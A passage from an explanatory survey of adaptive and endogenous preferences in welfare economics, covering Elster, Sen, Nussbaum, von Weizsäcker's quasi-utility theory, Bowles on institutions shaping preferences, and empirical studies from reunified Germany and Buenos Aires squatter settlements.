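Amartya Sen used a similar idea to criticise measures of welfare based on how satisfied people say they are. In his 1985 book *Commodities and Capabilities*, he cited a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Of the widowers surveyed, 48.5 per cent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 per cent of the widows. Sen saw no reason to think the widows were healthier. He argued that people who have long been deprived learn to expect little and to take pleasure in small mercies. He therefore proposed judging people's lives by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and to be.

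The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gave further examples in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. She earned less than the men and, unlike them, had no chance of promotion, but she did not see this as something to protest. In a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met women who had been malnourished and had lacked reliable clean water, but had seen nothing wrong with their situation until a government programme encouraged them to discuss it.

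Unlike the fox, many of these people may never have wanted what they lacked. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster had a narrower process in mind, in which people unconsciously reject an aspiration because being unable to fulfil it is painful. In the broader sense, people have adapted if they feel better about their lives than their circumstances warrant. Applying this definition requires someone to decide what the circumstances warrant. Nussbaum listed central capabilities, including bodily health, education and political participation, while Sen declined to fix a list and left the choice to public discussion.

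The survey of widows is better evidence that self-reports are unreliable than that the widows' wants had changed. The widows may have wanted to be healthy as much as the widowers did, but thought that aches and tiredness were normal, or that a widow ought not to complain. If so, their answers reflect a low standard of health, and their preference for health over illness could still be a good guide to their welfare.

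### The charge of paternalism

The main objection to Elster, Sen and Nussbaum is that they let outsiders overrule what people say they want. Everyone's wants have been shaped by something, including those of the rich and of philosophers. If wants count for less whenever they fit a person's circumstances, an official could dismiss the wants of almost anyone content with a life the official dislikes. Outsiders can also mistake a lack of options for a lack of ambition. A woman who stays in a badly paid job without complaint may know that she deserves more but that nobody else nearby is hiring.

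Nussbaum replied that governments should give people capabilities without requiring people to use them. A person with enough food can choose to fast, whereas a starving person has no such choice. This answers the charge when an opportunity is easy to refuse. It is less convincing when the list makes something compulsory, such as schooling, or when parents and children disagree about which opportunities matter.

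Elster's test for learning suggests another reply, that people who choose between two ways of life after trying both have judged for themselves which is better. Defenders of Sen and Nussbaum can add that taking wants at face value is not neutral, since it credits existing institutions for satisfying wants that they helped to keep small.

Respecting independent wants may also make people less satisfied. Elster's example was the British Industrial Revolution, when workers' wants may have grown faster than their ability to satisfy them. If so, a utilitarian would have to say the workers were worse off, even if they had more. Elster thought some of this frustration could be a sign of progress, because the workers had begun to want things that their old circumstances had kept them from wanting.

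The same difficulty affects measures of freedom. If a person's freedom depends only on having the options they prefer, the fox can make himself freer by ceasing to want grapes. Some philosophers therefore count the options that a reasonable person might prefer, which again requires an outside judge. *Adaptive Preferences, Self-expression and Preference-based Freedom Rankings* (2023) argues that a measure can avoid this by using a person's preferences with everything considered, including the value of expressing themselves through their choices. Someone who has given up meat, for example, may want butchers to stay open because avoiding meat would express less about them if they had no alternative.

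### Preferring what one is used to

Elster wants to know how a preference arose before letting it count, but von Weizsäcker generally refuses to ask. He compares a free choice to a secret ballot, which counts no matter why the voter marked it that way. In his view, an economist who respects individual choice should accept what people choose within their rights, whatever caused them to want it. To judge welfare, the economist then needs to know only how preferences change with circumstances.

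Let ρ(x) be the preferences that someone ends up with after having the basket of goods x for long enough to get used to it. Von Weizsäcker calls preferences adaptive if the following holds for any two baskets x and y:

if y is preferred to x under ρ(x), then y is also preferred to x under ρ(y).

He adds the same condition for "at least as good as". In his example, someone who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. The definition also allows a person to prefer whichever city they are used to. Fixed preferences satisfy it too, because ρ(x) and ρ(y) are then the same.

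The definition excludes people who always come to prefer what they don't have. Von Weizsäcker describes someone who sells a piano for €500, misses it, and buys a similar one for €700. If this person then receives a gift of €200, they are back where they started, although they welcomed every step. He calls such preferences anti-adaptive and expects them to be rare, because traders could repeatedly profit from people who have them, and those people would learn from their losses.

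Von Weizsäcker (2005) noted in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* that his use of "adaptive preferences" is closely related to Elster's. Both accounts cover a fox who is used to living without grapes and values them less than he would if he ate them every day.

There is good evidence that people favour what they have. In many experiments, people value a coffee mug more highly if they happen to own it. Von Weizsäcker also counts eating habits, and mentions that Prussian kings had to push their subjects to eat potatoes, which the subjects later preferred to other staple foods. But he includes cases in which tastes need not have changed. Someone may stay in a flat only because moving is expensive, or keep buying a brand because learning about others takes time. He accepts this because, in his theory, the reason for a choice does not affect whether it counts.

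A medical study raises a problem for that position. In 2013 Scott Halpern and colleagues asked terminally ill patients to choose between care aimed at comfort and care aimed at extending life. Of the patients whose form had comfort already ticked, 77 per cent chose it, compared with only 43 per cent of those whose form had life extension ticked. The researchers then explained that they had assigned the forms at random and invited the patients to change their answers, but only 2 of 132 did. The patients kept to their initial choice, as preference conservatism predicts, but for many of them that choice had depended on which box the researchers ticked. Von Weizsäcker did set a limit on acceptable influences, arguing in a 2014 essay on markets and democracy that preferences remain a legitimate standard as long as nobody has a monopoly on influencing them.

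### Paths of improvement

If someone used to basket A prefers A to B, and someone used to B prefers B to A, neither would agree to switch. Von Weizsäcker asks whether the person used to A might reach B through a series of smaller changes. He calls the series an improvement sequence if the person, judging by their tastes just before each change, prefers the new basket to the old one. If such a sequence leads from A to B and none leads from B to A, he considers B superior in one sense.

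This works only if improvement sequences never return to their starting point, because otherwise A would be superior to B and B superior to A. Two theorems connect this requirement to preference conservatism.

Theorem 1 states that if preferences are adaptive, no improvement sequence can run in a circle. It relies on three further assumptions:

- Continuity: tiny changes in the baskets or in a person's tastes do not suddenly reverse a preference.
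- Non-satiation: people always prefer to have more of everything they already have.
- Regularity: with two goods, if two different tastes each define a curve of baskets exactly as good as a given one, the curves meet only at that basket or coincide completely. With more goods, regularity includes a further condition, which von Weizsäcker calls a triangle inequality.

The full proof is long, but he gives a short one for a special case. Suppose that we could measure satisfaction on a single scale and that people are always most satisfied with a basket once they are used to it. Each step of an improvement sequence raises satisfaction, and getting used to the new basket cannot lower it. The person ends up more satisfied than at the start, so they cannot be back at the original basket with their original tastes.

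Theorem 2 proves the implication in the opposite direction. If no improvement sequence is circular and, at constant prices and income, a person's purchases always settle at the same basket whatever their initial tastes, then there is a function V, independent of the person's current tastes, such that V(y) > V(x) exactly when an improvement sequence leads from x to y. The person's preferences are therefore adaptive.

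Von Weizsäcker calls V a quasi-utility function. It ranks every basket, as an ordinary utility function does, and it describes what the person will buy in the long run. But a person offered two baskets now might choose the one with the lower V.

### Tea and coffee

An example with two goods, based on one of von Weizsäcker's, shows what V does. Let z be the ratio of tea to coffee that someone buys, w the ratio they are used to, and p the price of a cup of tea divided by that of a cup of coffee. In one version of his demand equation,

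z = √(w/p).

Suppose tea and coffee cost the same and a person is used to equal amounts of each. The price of tea then falls to a quarter of the price of coffee. At first they buy twice as much tea as coffee. Once they are used to that ratio, they buy 2.8 times as much, and the ratio keeps rising until it reaches 4, when they spend the same amount on each drink. They end up buying what a person with fixed preferences and the utility function V = tea × coffee would have bought immediately.

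The demand equation also determines how the person ranks baskets along the way. Someone who is used to a cups of tea and b cups of coffee a week ranks a basket of x cups of tea and y cups of coffee by

−a/x − b/y.

Their usual basket always scores −2, so they will accept a change only if the new basket scores higher than that.

A person used to 4 cups of tea and 16 of coffee would refuse to switch to 16 of tea and 8 of coffee, because by their tastes the new basket scores −4/16 − 16/8, or −2.25, while their current one scores −2. Someone used to the second basket would also refuse to switch to the first, which by their tastes scores −16/4 − 8/16, or −4.5, while their current one scores −2.

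If the first person is instead offered 8 cups of tea and 11 of coffee, they accept, because this scores about −1.95. Once they are used to it, they also accept the basket of 16 and 8 that they refused when it was offered directly, because it now scores −8/16 − 11/8, or about −1.88.

A person who has moved from the first basket to the last can never return through a series of changes they welcome. The sum a/x + b/y is at least 2√(ab/xy), by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. For the new basket to score above −2, this sum must be below 2, which is possible only if xy is greater than ab. Every accepted change therefore raises the product of the two quantities, which is 64 for the first basket, 88 for the second and 128 for the third.

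The example assumes that habits are not too strong. If z were w/√p, doubling the habitual ratio would double the ratio bought, and the same fall in the price of tea would make the ratio double again and again. There would then be no long-run demand from which to construct V.

### Three towns in a circle

Tea and coffee can be mixed in any proportion, but many important choices cannot. Suppose someone can live in one of three towns, A, B or C, and ranks them as follows:

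| Used to living in | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

Each row is complete and transitive, and each pair of towns meets the definition of adaptive preferences. Someone used to A prefers B to A, and still does once used to B. The same pattern holds for moving from B to C and from C to A. Yet the person can move from A to B to C and back to A, preferring the new town to the old one each time.

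Von Weizsäcker gives this pattern to show that his theorem needs more than the definition. His triangle inequality assumption excludes it. It requires that whenever an improvement sequence leads from x through y to z, some weighted average of x and z could replace y as the intermediate step. In the move from A through B to C, this would have to be a mixture of A and C that the person welcomes when used to A, and from which they would then welcome C. With three separate towns there is no such mixture, unless spending half the year in A and half in C counts as one, and the person might not like that.

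Von Weizsäcker defends the triangle inequality as part of preference conservatism. A person who resists change should not need a detour through y if something closer to both x and z would do. This is plausible for food and drink, but much less so for careers, marriages or constitutions, where a compromise between two options may not exist or may be worse than either. The theorem is therefore least reliable for comparing whole institutions, unless they differ mainly in something that can vary by degrees, such as the length of the working day.

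### Critics of the quasi-utility function

The theorems establish which baskets a person can reach, but calling this progress requires a further assumption, which von Weizsäcker's improvement axiom provides. Under this axiom, people prefer following an improvement sequence that will not return to the start to staying at the same basket, even though they know their tastes will change along the way.

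Christoph Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty* (2014), finds this believable for someone learning to enjoy the piano but not for someone taking up alcohol or tobacco. Hammond's potential addict, who would rather never smoke than smoke for life, illustrates the second case. Continuing to smoke is an improvement by the tastes the addict has at each later stage, yet the same person as a teenager would refuse the whole path. Vanberg also notes that the axiom introduces a new kind of preference, between whole sequences of baskets. If an economist can ask people which sequence they prefer, it is unclear why a single ranking of baskets is needed as well.

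His more serious objection is that V could be used to justify coercion. The tea drinker who is used to 4 cups of tea and 16 of coffee does not want to switch to 16 of tea and 8 of coffee, but V ranks the second basket higher. If V measures what is truly better, a government could justify imposing the switch, as when a parent makes a child practise the piano. If what matters is instead that people choose for themselves, as Vanberg points out, no one needs a single correct ranking, and it makes no difference whether preferences are adaptive.

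Someone forced from 4 and 16 to 16 and 8 would come to prefer the new basket, but someone forced in the opposite direction would come to prefer theirs too. If people generally favour what they are used to, their later approval of an imposed change is weak evidence that it was good for them, which is also Elster's worry about the fox.

Von Weizsäcker thinks that voters with conservative preferences would reject many new products and projects that they would welcome after living with them, so a society that decided everything by majority vote would stagnate. He regards markets as a way to avoid this, because an entrepreneur can introduce a product without majority approval. This reduces the need for coercion when people are free not to buy, but it does not help with a motorway or a law, which affects everyone at once.

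Other critics doubted that V exists in enough cases to be useful. Von Weizsäcker's 1971 article covered only two goods and tastes that depend on the previous period's consumption. Albert and Hahnel report that Ahmad El-Safty extended the analysis beyond both restrictions, but found that a long-run utility function exists only if any good for which tastes change is separable from all the others. Roughly, this means that how much of that good people consume does not affect how they rank the others. Robert Pollak also concluded that the approach works only in a narrow class of cases. Von Weizsäcker recalled in 2005 that nobody in economic theory had followed up his article.

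His later theorems cover any number of goods, but they rely on the triangle inequality and on long-run purchases not depending on initial tastes. He acknowledges that the second condition can fail. Two people with the same income and prices may then settle into different habits, and one of them may be stuck with a basket that is better than any similar basket but worse than a less similar one.

Albert and Hahnel object instead that people in the 1971 model form habits without noticing, whereas real people sometimes choose an activity partly because of what it will teach them to enjoy. Someone who takes piano lessons for this reason considers both how much they will enjoy the lessons now and how the lessons will change their tastes. They think such deliberate choices raise more important questions about welfare than unnoticed habits do, and that the focus on unnoticed habits led economists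 into technical work on consumer demand.

Von Weizsäcker argued in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014) that institutions can be stable and legitimate only if preferences are adaptive, so welfare economics is possible wherever institutions are reasonably stable. Vanberg replied that institutions change constantly, and that the argument from stability counts at most against anti-adaptive preferences, since people could behave fairly predictably even if their preferences were neither adaptive nor anti-adaptive.

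In his most recent book, *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* (2024), von Weizsäcker keeps the same definition of the problem and extends the theory to imitation, advertising and government policy. The simplest version of the model assumes that people fully adjust to each basket before the next change. For tastes that adjust gradually, he proves that improvement sequences cannot be circular if preferences are "smoothly adaptive", meaning that a person's satisfaction with a constant basket never falls while they get used to it.

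The book also applies the theory to two standard tests of economic policy. A change passes the Hicks–Kaldor test if those who gain could compensate those who lose and still be better off. It passes the Scitovsky test if, in addition, the losers could not profitably pay the gainers to give up the change. For the simple model, von Weizsäcker shows that when preferences are adaptive, a rise in national income that passes these tests by people's initial preferences also counts as a rise at the new equilibrium prices. Neither test requires the gainers to actually compensate the losers, so a policy can pass both and still leave some people worse off.

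## How markets and institutions shape what people want, 1998–2026

Von Weizsäcker studied how people get used to the goods they have. Bowles argued in 1998 that people also change depending on how they obtain goods. They might buy food in a shop, share it with relatives or collect a ration from an official. They deal with different people on different terms in each case, and different behavior works well.

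His argument begins with contracts that specify every duty and that courts enforce at no cost. Every contract in Arrow and Debreu's model is of this kind. Under such a contract, neither side has any reason to care about the other's character, or any way to change it. The economist James Buchanan wrote in 1975 that he did not know his fruit seller personally and had no need to know whether the man was rich or poor. They could trade because they agreed on who owned what.

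An employment contract can fix the hours and the wage, but rarely how hard or how carefully someone works. That depends partly on the employee's work ethic, so the employer has a reason to care about it. A job may also last for years, which gives the employer time to influence the employee. Bowles gives the example of firms that offer lifetime employment and look after their workers like a parent. Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves some contingencies or duties unspecified or unenforceable. Bowles argues that incomplete contracts give people both a motive and the means to change each other's preferences.

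### Why contracts are incomplete

In their introduction to *Incomplete Markets*, Magill and Quinzii give two reasons, adapted from the economist Oliver Williamson, why contracts don't cover every possible event. One is that people have limited time and ability to plan. A couple who hire a builder would have to agree in advance what happens if the floor turns out to be rotten, the tiles are out of stock or the builder breaks a wrist. Thinking of every such case and settling it would take more effort than most of them are worth.

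The other reason is that people break promises when they gain by it. Rosa, who owes Sam 4 units if it rains, might claim that the rain was only drizzle. Someone has to check the weather and make her pay. A contract survives only if it is worth more to the two sides than it costs to monitor and enforce.

The cost of using contracts and the temptation to break promises are both smallest when people exchange goods and money on the spot. Magill and Quinzii use this to explain why people buy most goods when they need them and rely on a limited number of financial contracts to move income between dates and states of the world. Computers have made complicated contracts cheaper to use, which helps explain the growth of new kinds of securities and mortgages. But Magill and Quinzii expect that the temptation to break promises will always limit how far people can share risks.

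From the late 1960s, economists studied economies with too few securities to cover every possible state of the world, usually without modelling why the other securities were missing. These models still assume fixed preferences. Even so, Oliver Hart showed in 1975 that such an economy may have no equilibrium, and that adding a security can leave everyone worse off.

### Five ways an economy can change people

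Bowles drew on psychology, anthropology and experimental economics to identify five ways in which economic institutions may affect preferences: how a choice appears to people, what motivates them, which norms spread, what their work teaches them and how they bring up children.

People may make a different choice from the same options when the situation looks like a market. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. In 1994 Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues described the game to some players as an exchange and gave the role of proposer to those who had done well in a quiz. These proposers offered less than those the experimenters had picked at random and simply told to divide $10. Something similar happens outside the laboratory. In Rwanda, custom obliges people to share inherited land with relatives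 who have too little, but a 1997 study found that the obligation does not apply if the owner bought the land.

Bowles thought that most people are capable of both selfish and generous behaviour, and that the setting brings out one or the other. He did not conclude that markets make people selfish by nature. When Alvin Roth and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in four countries, the highest offers came from the United States and the former Yugoslavia, which Bowles considered the most and the least market-oriented of the four. If people kept behaving selfishly after the market-like setting was gone, their preferences would have changed, but he knew of no evidence that this happens.

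Rewards can make people like an activity less. Psychologists' explanation is that people want to feel competent and in charge of what they do, and find this harder when they are doing it for a reward. In a 1974 field experiment that Bowles describes, William Upton offered money to some of 1,261 prospective blood donors in Kansas City and Denver. Among people whose past donations showed strong motivation, those offered money were substantially less likely to give blood than those who were not. Among people with little motivation, the offer seemed to increase donations, but the difference was not statistically significant.

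Symbolic prizes, deadlines and close supervision have similar effects, so this is not specific to money or markets, and replacing a payment with a supervisor might not help. We also can't tell from Upton's result whether the regular donors had come to care less about giving blood or disliked being paid for it. An experimenter could find out by withdrawing the offer and seeing whether they came back.

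The form of trade also affects whether people benefit from being trustworthy. Ammar Siamwalla found in the 1970s that wholesale rice traders in Thailand dealt with each other impersonally, because a buyer could easily check the quality of the rice. Buyers of raw rubber could not judge its quality at the point of sale, so they relied on sellers they knew and trusted. Peter Kollock reproduced this contrast in a 1994 experiment, in which players committed to particular trading partners when quality varied and they could not make contracts about it, but not when they could make such contracts.

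The causation can also run from norms to contracts. The economic historian Avner Greif compared two groups of medieval Mediterranean traders. The Maghribi traders enforced agreements through their own community. The more individualistic Genoese could not do this, so they had more reason to develop formal third-party enforcement, which was eventually more successful. Bowles suggests that a society may therefore settle into one of two stable combinations, strong trust with loose contracts or weak trust with detailed contracts.

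People may apply what they learn at work to the rest of their lives. In the 1960s Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people tasks that took less than four hours and did not mention family or society. The tasks still changed what people said about how to organise a group and about the individual's place in society. Melvin Kohn and colleagues studied working men in the United States, Japan and Poland. Men who decided for themselves how to do their jobs also valued independence more in their children and their leisure. Kohn followed people over time and found evidence that independent people seek out such jobs, but he also found that the job affected the person.

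The economy also influences how adults raise children. A 1959 study of 79 mostly non-literate societies found that how people made a living was a good predictor of whether they trained children to be compliant or assertive. Hunter-gatherers tended to encourage independence, while farming societies with marked differences of rank tended to encourage obedience.

In modern economies, schools do much to shape what people want. Two American studies from the 1970s found that supervisors gave better ratings to employees whose colleagues described them as dependable, punctual and persevering, and that pupils with these traits got better grades than others with similar test scores. People whose peers described them as creative or independent did worse both at work and at school. The schools rewarded the same traits as the employers, but the studies do not show that the schools produced those traits.

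### How a habit of helping can collapse

A person's own work does not fully explain their values. Robert Edgerton found in 1971 that farmers in mainly herding tribes valued independence almost twice as much as farmers in mainly farming tribes. People also seem to copy those around them. Bowles built a small model in which a trait spreads partly because it benefits the people who have it and partly because it is common.

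Suppose that some people help those they deal with and others do not, and let p be the share who help. Helping becomes more common if

α · σ · (p − k) + (1 − α) · (b₁ − b₂) > 0,

where b₁ is the average payoff of people who help and b₂ that of people who do not. The number α is the weight of conformity relative to payoffs, σ is the strength of the pull towards what is common, and k is the share of helpers at which conformity favours neither trait.

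Suppose helping costs the helper 1 and is worth 3 to the other person. If people meet at random, everyone is equally likely to receive help, so helpers end up worse off than non-helpers by 1. In a village where people deal mostly with relatives and neighbours, helpers may meet other helpers more often. Let δ measure this sorting, from 0 if people meet at random to 1 if they meet only their own type, and let p be the share of helpers in the population. A helper then meets another helper with probability δ + (1 − δ)p, and a non-helper meets one with probability (1 − δ)p. The difference is δ, so the average payoff to helpers, b₁, minus the average payoff to non-helpers, b₂, is 3δ − 1.

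If α and k are both ½ and σ is 2, helping spreads only when p, the share of people who help, is greater than 1 − 1.5δ. With δ at 0.2, more than 70 per cent of people must help for the habit to survive. The threshold rises to 85 per cent if a new road brings more dealings with strangers and δ falls to 0.1. In a village where everyone helped until newcomers who do not help came to make up a quarter of the population, 75 per cent would still help, which is enough to sustain the habit when δ is 0.2 but not when it is 0.1.

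This may explain why norms sometimes change quickly when markets expand. Bowles cites Florencia Mallon's history of villages in the central highlands of Peru, where each household owed the community labour on roads and irrigation. In the early twentieth century many villagers left to work in distant mines and sent money instead. Richer peasants sold their crops further away and depended less on their neighbours. Eventually the villages could not enforce even these payments. But the villagers may have stopped contributing only because nobody could make them. That would be a change in incentives, and the history does not establish that they had also come to value cooperation less.

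In the model, conformity can also keep a trait common even if the people who have it do worse than others. Bowles gives blood feuds as an example. A population's preferences may therefore be stable without benefiting the people who hold them.

Bowles thought most of his five effects were plausible, but that few had evidence that would "convince a confirmed skeptic". In particular, he wrote that researchers did not know how long a trait lasts after the setting that produced it is gone.

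### From one game to another

Bowles's test for changed preferences requires that behaviour learned in one setting carry over to another. He describes a 1995 experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer that could check for this. Groups of five played a public goods game, in which each player chooses how much money to keep and how much to put into a common fund. If each pound in the fund pays 40p to each player, the group gets £2 for every pound contributed. The contributor gets back only 40p of that, so a selfish player contributes nothing.

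Other groups played a version in which the experimenters assigned the payoffs to players at random, so each player could expect a fifth of the group's total. Keeping a pound added 20p to a player's expected payoff, while putting it in the fund added 40p, so even a selfish player would contribute everything. Half of the participants in each version could talk before each round.

After eight rounds, all groups played seven rounds of the ordinary game with the same partners. Among those who were allowed to talk, people who had first played the random version contributed significantly less than people who had played the ordinary game throughout. They also showed less concern for fairness in questionnaires. Frohlich and Oppenheimer concluded that the random version had given people no practice in ethical reasoning, because self-interest alone led them to the best result.

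Everyone faced the same incentives in the last seven rounds, so current incentives cannot explain the difference, but beliefs might. Groups that had talked during eight rounds of the ordinary game had learned whether their partners kept their word when it was costly, while the other groups had never seen this tested. The questionnaires suggest that motives differed as well, but the results don't show that the effect lasted beyond those seven rounds.

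Robert Karasek's study covers Swedish workers from 1968 to 1974, when many employers were experimenting with new ways of organising jobs. Workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics, and the opposite happened to workers whose jobs became more active. The result was statistically significant in eight of nine groups after allowing for education and family background. Because Karasek followed the same people as their jobs changed, the result is harder to explain by active people choosing active jobs.

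The change extended beyond work, as Bowles's test requires, but the workers were still in the jobs that caused it. Someone with a dull job may come home too discouraged to go to a political meeting, then start going again after finding a better job. A stricter test would require people who have left the old institution.

### East and West Germans after 1990

German reunification provided such a test. From 1949 until October 1990, East Germans lived in a communist state that controlled most of the economy. They then came under West German institutions. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) asked whether the old system still affected what people wanted from government. They used a panel survey that asked Germans in 1997 and 2002 who should provide financial security for families, the old, the sick, the unemployed and people in need of care. They counted the answers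 "only the state" and "mostly the state" as support for the state. The sample contained about 11,400 sets of answers from West Germans and 7,000 from East Germans.

In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely to support a leading role for the state than West Germans with similar incomes, education, jobs and families. The gap was widest among people who had lived longest under communism. It was 3 to 11 points, depending on the question, for those born after 1975 and 21 to 49 points for those born in 1930 or earlier. Voting showed a similar divide in 1998, when the successor to East Germany's ruling party won about 20 per cent of the vote in the East and 1 or 2 per cent in the West.

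Self-interest explains part of the gap, because the East was poorer and its residents had more to gain from redistribution. When Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln controlled for the money that each German state received from the others and from the federal government, the gap shrank by about a quarter. Controlling for benefits paid to each household made almost no difference.

They also tested whether a difference in beliefs explained the gap. East Germans were 11 points more likely to agree that social conditions determine a person's possibilities in life, and people who agreed were more likely to favour the state. But allowing for this belief reduced the gap only slightly.

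Other beliefs could still matter. Someone who grew up with state pensions may know more about how well they work, or may trust private insurers less. Wanting the state to provide pensions is usually a derived preference, because it depends on what a person thinks the state can do. The survey therefore shows that past institutions affect political attitudes after the incentives have changed, but not whether East and West Germans differ in what they fundamentally want.

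The comparison also assumes that the two populations would have had similar attitudes if Germany had stayed united. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln pointed out that average incomes in East and West were almost identical before the war, and that, judging by the elections of 1898, the West had if anything been more favourable to state intervention. But Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, found that the two sides of the later border already differed in many social and economic characteristics before the war. The war and the occupying armies also affected the two parts differently, and a fifth of East Germans, who were not typical of the rest, fled to the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961.

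If people who disliked state control were more likely to flee East Germany, those who remained would have favoured the state even if communism had changed nobody's mind. Flight could also explain some of the wider gap among older people, since they were mostly the ones who could choose to leave before 1961. It cannot explain why individual East Germans moved towards West German views after reunification. From 1997 to 2002 the gap narrowed by between 2.3 and 6.9 points, and about two thirds of this came from people changing their minds. The rest came from older people dying and younger people coming of age.

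In *Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)* (2007), Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln expected the gap between East and West Germans' views on the state's role to close within one to two generations. When the survey they used repeated its questions in 2017, the gap was closing much more slowly. Since 2002 it had narrowed significantly only on support for the unemployed, and people who had answered in 1997, 2002 and 2017 had on average stopped converging.

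The 2017 survey also included people born in the 1990s, who had never lived in a divided Germany. Those with at least one East German parent were more likely to want the state to support families and the old. Being born in the East made no clear difference. This suggests that parents passed on their attitudes, as Bowles's account of upbringing would predict, and that an institution can influence people who have never lived under it.

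### Squatters with and without land titles

A land dispute near Buenos Aires allowed a cleaner comparison. In 1981 about 1,800 families occupied wasteland in San Francisco Solano. They believed it belonged to the state, but it had thirteen private owners. In 1984 the provincial government passed a law to buy the land and give it to the squatters. Eight owners accepted the compensation and five went to court. By 2003 one of the five had given in, and the other four cases were still unresolved. Some families therefore had legal titles while their neighbours had none, depending on who had owned their plot.

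Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky (2004), in *Property Rights and Beliefs*, used this accident to study how ownership affects people. The squatters could not have known in 1981 which owners would go to court, and families on the two kinds of land had been similar in age, education and nationality. In 2003 an organisation that worked in the area surveyed a random sample of plots for the researchers, who analysed the 313 households that had arrived by the end of 1985, before the owners decided whether to go to court. Some families had been offered a title but did not get one, for example because they had not completed the registration. Since these families might differ from the rest, the researchers based their estimates on who had been offered a title.

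They asked four questions about beliefs that they thought would help a market economy work. The figures are the percentages of people who gave the answer in the first column.

| Answer | Squatters without titles | Squatters with titles | Buenos Aires residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is possible to succeed on your own | 32 | 44 | 44 |
| Money is important for happiness | 49 | 67 | 67 |
| People who make an effort end up better off | 74 | 78 | 73 |
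| You can trust other people | 30 | 41 | 48 |

Titles made a statistically significant difference to every answer except the one about effort, on which squatters without titles already resembled other city residents. The differences remained after Di Tella and colleagues controlled for income, education and house size, so they do not seem to arise only because titles made people richer. The effects were similar for families that received titles around 1990 and those that received them in 1997 or 1998, so they had not faded after more than ten years. The study could not apply Bowles's test, however, because the families still had their titles.

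The study gives stronger evidence about cause than the German one, but its questions were about how the world works, not what people want. Di Tella and colleagues made this distinction themselves, and called the published version *The Formation of Beliefs* (2007). Someone who receives a land title learns that the law can protect people like them, and may reasonably become more trusting. Owners may instead adopt beliefs that are convenient for them. Believing that success depends on themselves may help them work harder or feel better about having more than their neighbours. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. The question about money comes closest to measuring a preference, but a person can believe that money brings happiness without wanting it more than before.

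*Effects of land titling on the urban poor* (2017) reproduced the results of a companion study by Galiani and Schargrodsky, which used the same natural experiment to examine how titles affect families' investment in their homes. The replication supports the quality of the natural experiment, but it did not cover the answers about beliefs.

### When better contracts make things worse

Bowles thought these effects should make governments cautious about incentives. Ernst Fehr and his co-authors set up experimental labour markets in which a "firm" offered a wage and a "worker" then chose how much effort to make. If both cared only about money, the firm would offer the lowest wage and the worker would make the least effort. Instead, firms paid more than they had to and workers did more than the minimum. When the experimenters introduced monitoring and fines for shirking, effort fell significantly.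 They interpreted this to mean that explicit penalties can destroy the trust the exchange had depended on.

If that is right, making a contract slightly more complete can make both sides worse off. Hart had shown that adding a security can harm everyone even when preferences are fixed. Bowles adds that a more detailed contract may weaken norms that people still need for whatever the contract leaves out. Arrow had suggested in 1971 that norms, including moral codes, may develop to compensate for market failures. An economy with complete contracts could do without these norms, but one that only moves closer to complete contracts may lose more from weaker norms than it gains from better contracts.

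Preferences also affect other people in ways that no contract covers. Everyone who deals with an honest person benefits from that honesty without paying for it, and people who live with a smoker suffer from the smoker's taste for cigarettes. When Rosa's loudspeaker kept Sam awake, a market for quiet could in principle have solved the problem, but it is hard to imagine a market in which Sam pays Rosa to become considerate. There is therefore no reason to expect people to acquire the preferences that would be best for everyone, even if all their trades are voluntary.

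The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1986 that the operation of a market cannot in itself raise questions of value, because nobody in it is compelled. Bowles replies that a trade can concern outsiders if it changes the people who make it. Most people accept this argument about schools, where the public has an interest in what kind of adults the children become, and Bowles extends it to jobs and markets.

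Bowles also acknowledges good reasons for treating preferences as given. The assumption rules out the easy explanations that Stigler and Becker objected to, provides a simple framework for many questions, and reflects a sensible distrust of governments that try to engineer people's characters. An economist who drops the assumption and counts a policy's effects on preferences has to judge which preferences are better, and Bowles leaves open how to do that.

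## Decisions that change the person who makes them, 2006–2024

Someone who emigrates may know in advance that a new society will change their values, and can take this into account before leaving. East Germans, who did not choose where they grew up, had no such decision to make, and neither did the squatters near Buenos Aires, who did not choose which of them would get land titles. *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a short essay by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, discusses emigration and parenthood as cases in which a person's present values may favor one choice and their predictable later values another. Unlike an agent with fixed preferences, an emigrant or a new parent is partly choosing which preferences to have.

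### Old Person and New Person

In *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that decision theory fits only middle-sized decisions, just as Newtonian physics works for middle-sized objects but not for subatomic particles or on the scale of outer space. Some decisions are too small for it. A shopper facing a row of identical soup tins has no reason to prefer one and just picks. Others are too big, because they change the person who has to judge the result. She called this kind of choice opting, which she had defined in *Opting* in the mid-1980s as a choice that alters a person's beliefs and utilities so much that they emerge a different person.

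People who opt know that they are making a momentous choice that they can hardly reverse. Others drift into an equally different life through a series of small steps, without ever deciding on the whole change. Von Weizsäcker's improvement sequences can resemble drifting, since a person who welcomes each step may never have considered where the steps lead.

Ullmann-Margalit described a man who hesitated to have children because he did not want to become as boring as his friends had when they became parents. He eventually had a child, became boring as he had predicted, and was happy. She called the man before the change Old Person and the man after it New Person. Old Person did not want the preferences that New Person has and approves of, so the choice was bad by his old preferences and good by his new ones.

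Old Person could ask which preferences he would prefer to have, and in some cases this helps. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018, published as a book in 2019) describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he cared a little more for frivolity. That wish gives him a reason to spend more time with a light-hearted friend. The question does not help the reluctant father, because his preferences about his preferences changed too. Pettigrew also objects that this approach gives such higher-order preferences a veto over everything else a person wants.

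### What a future parent cannot know

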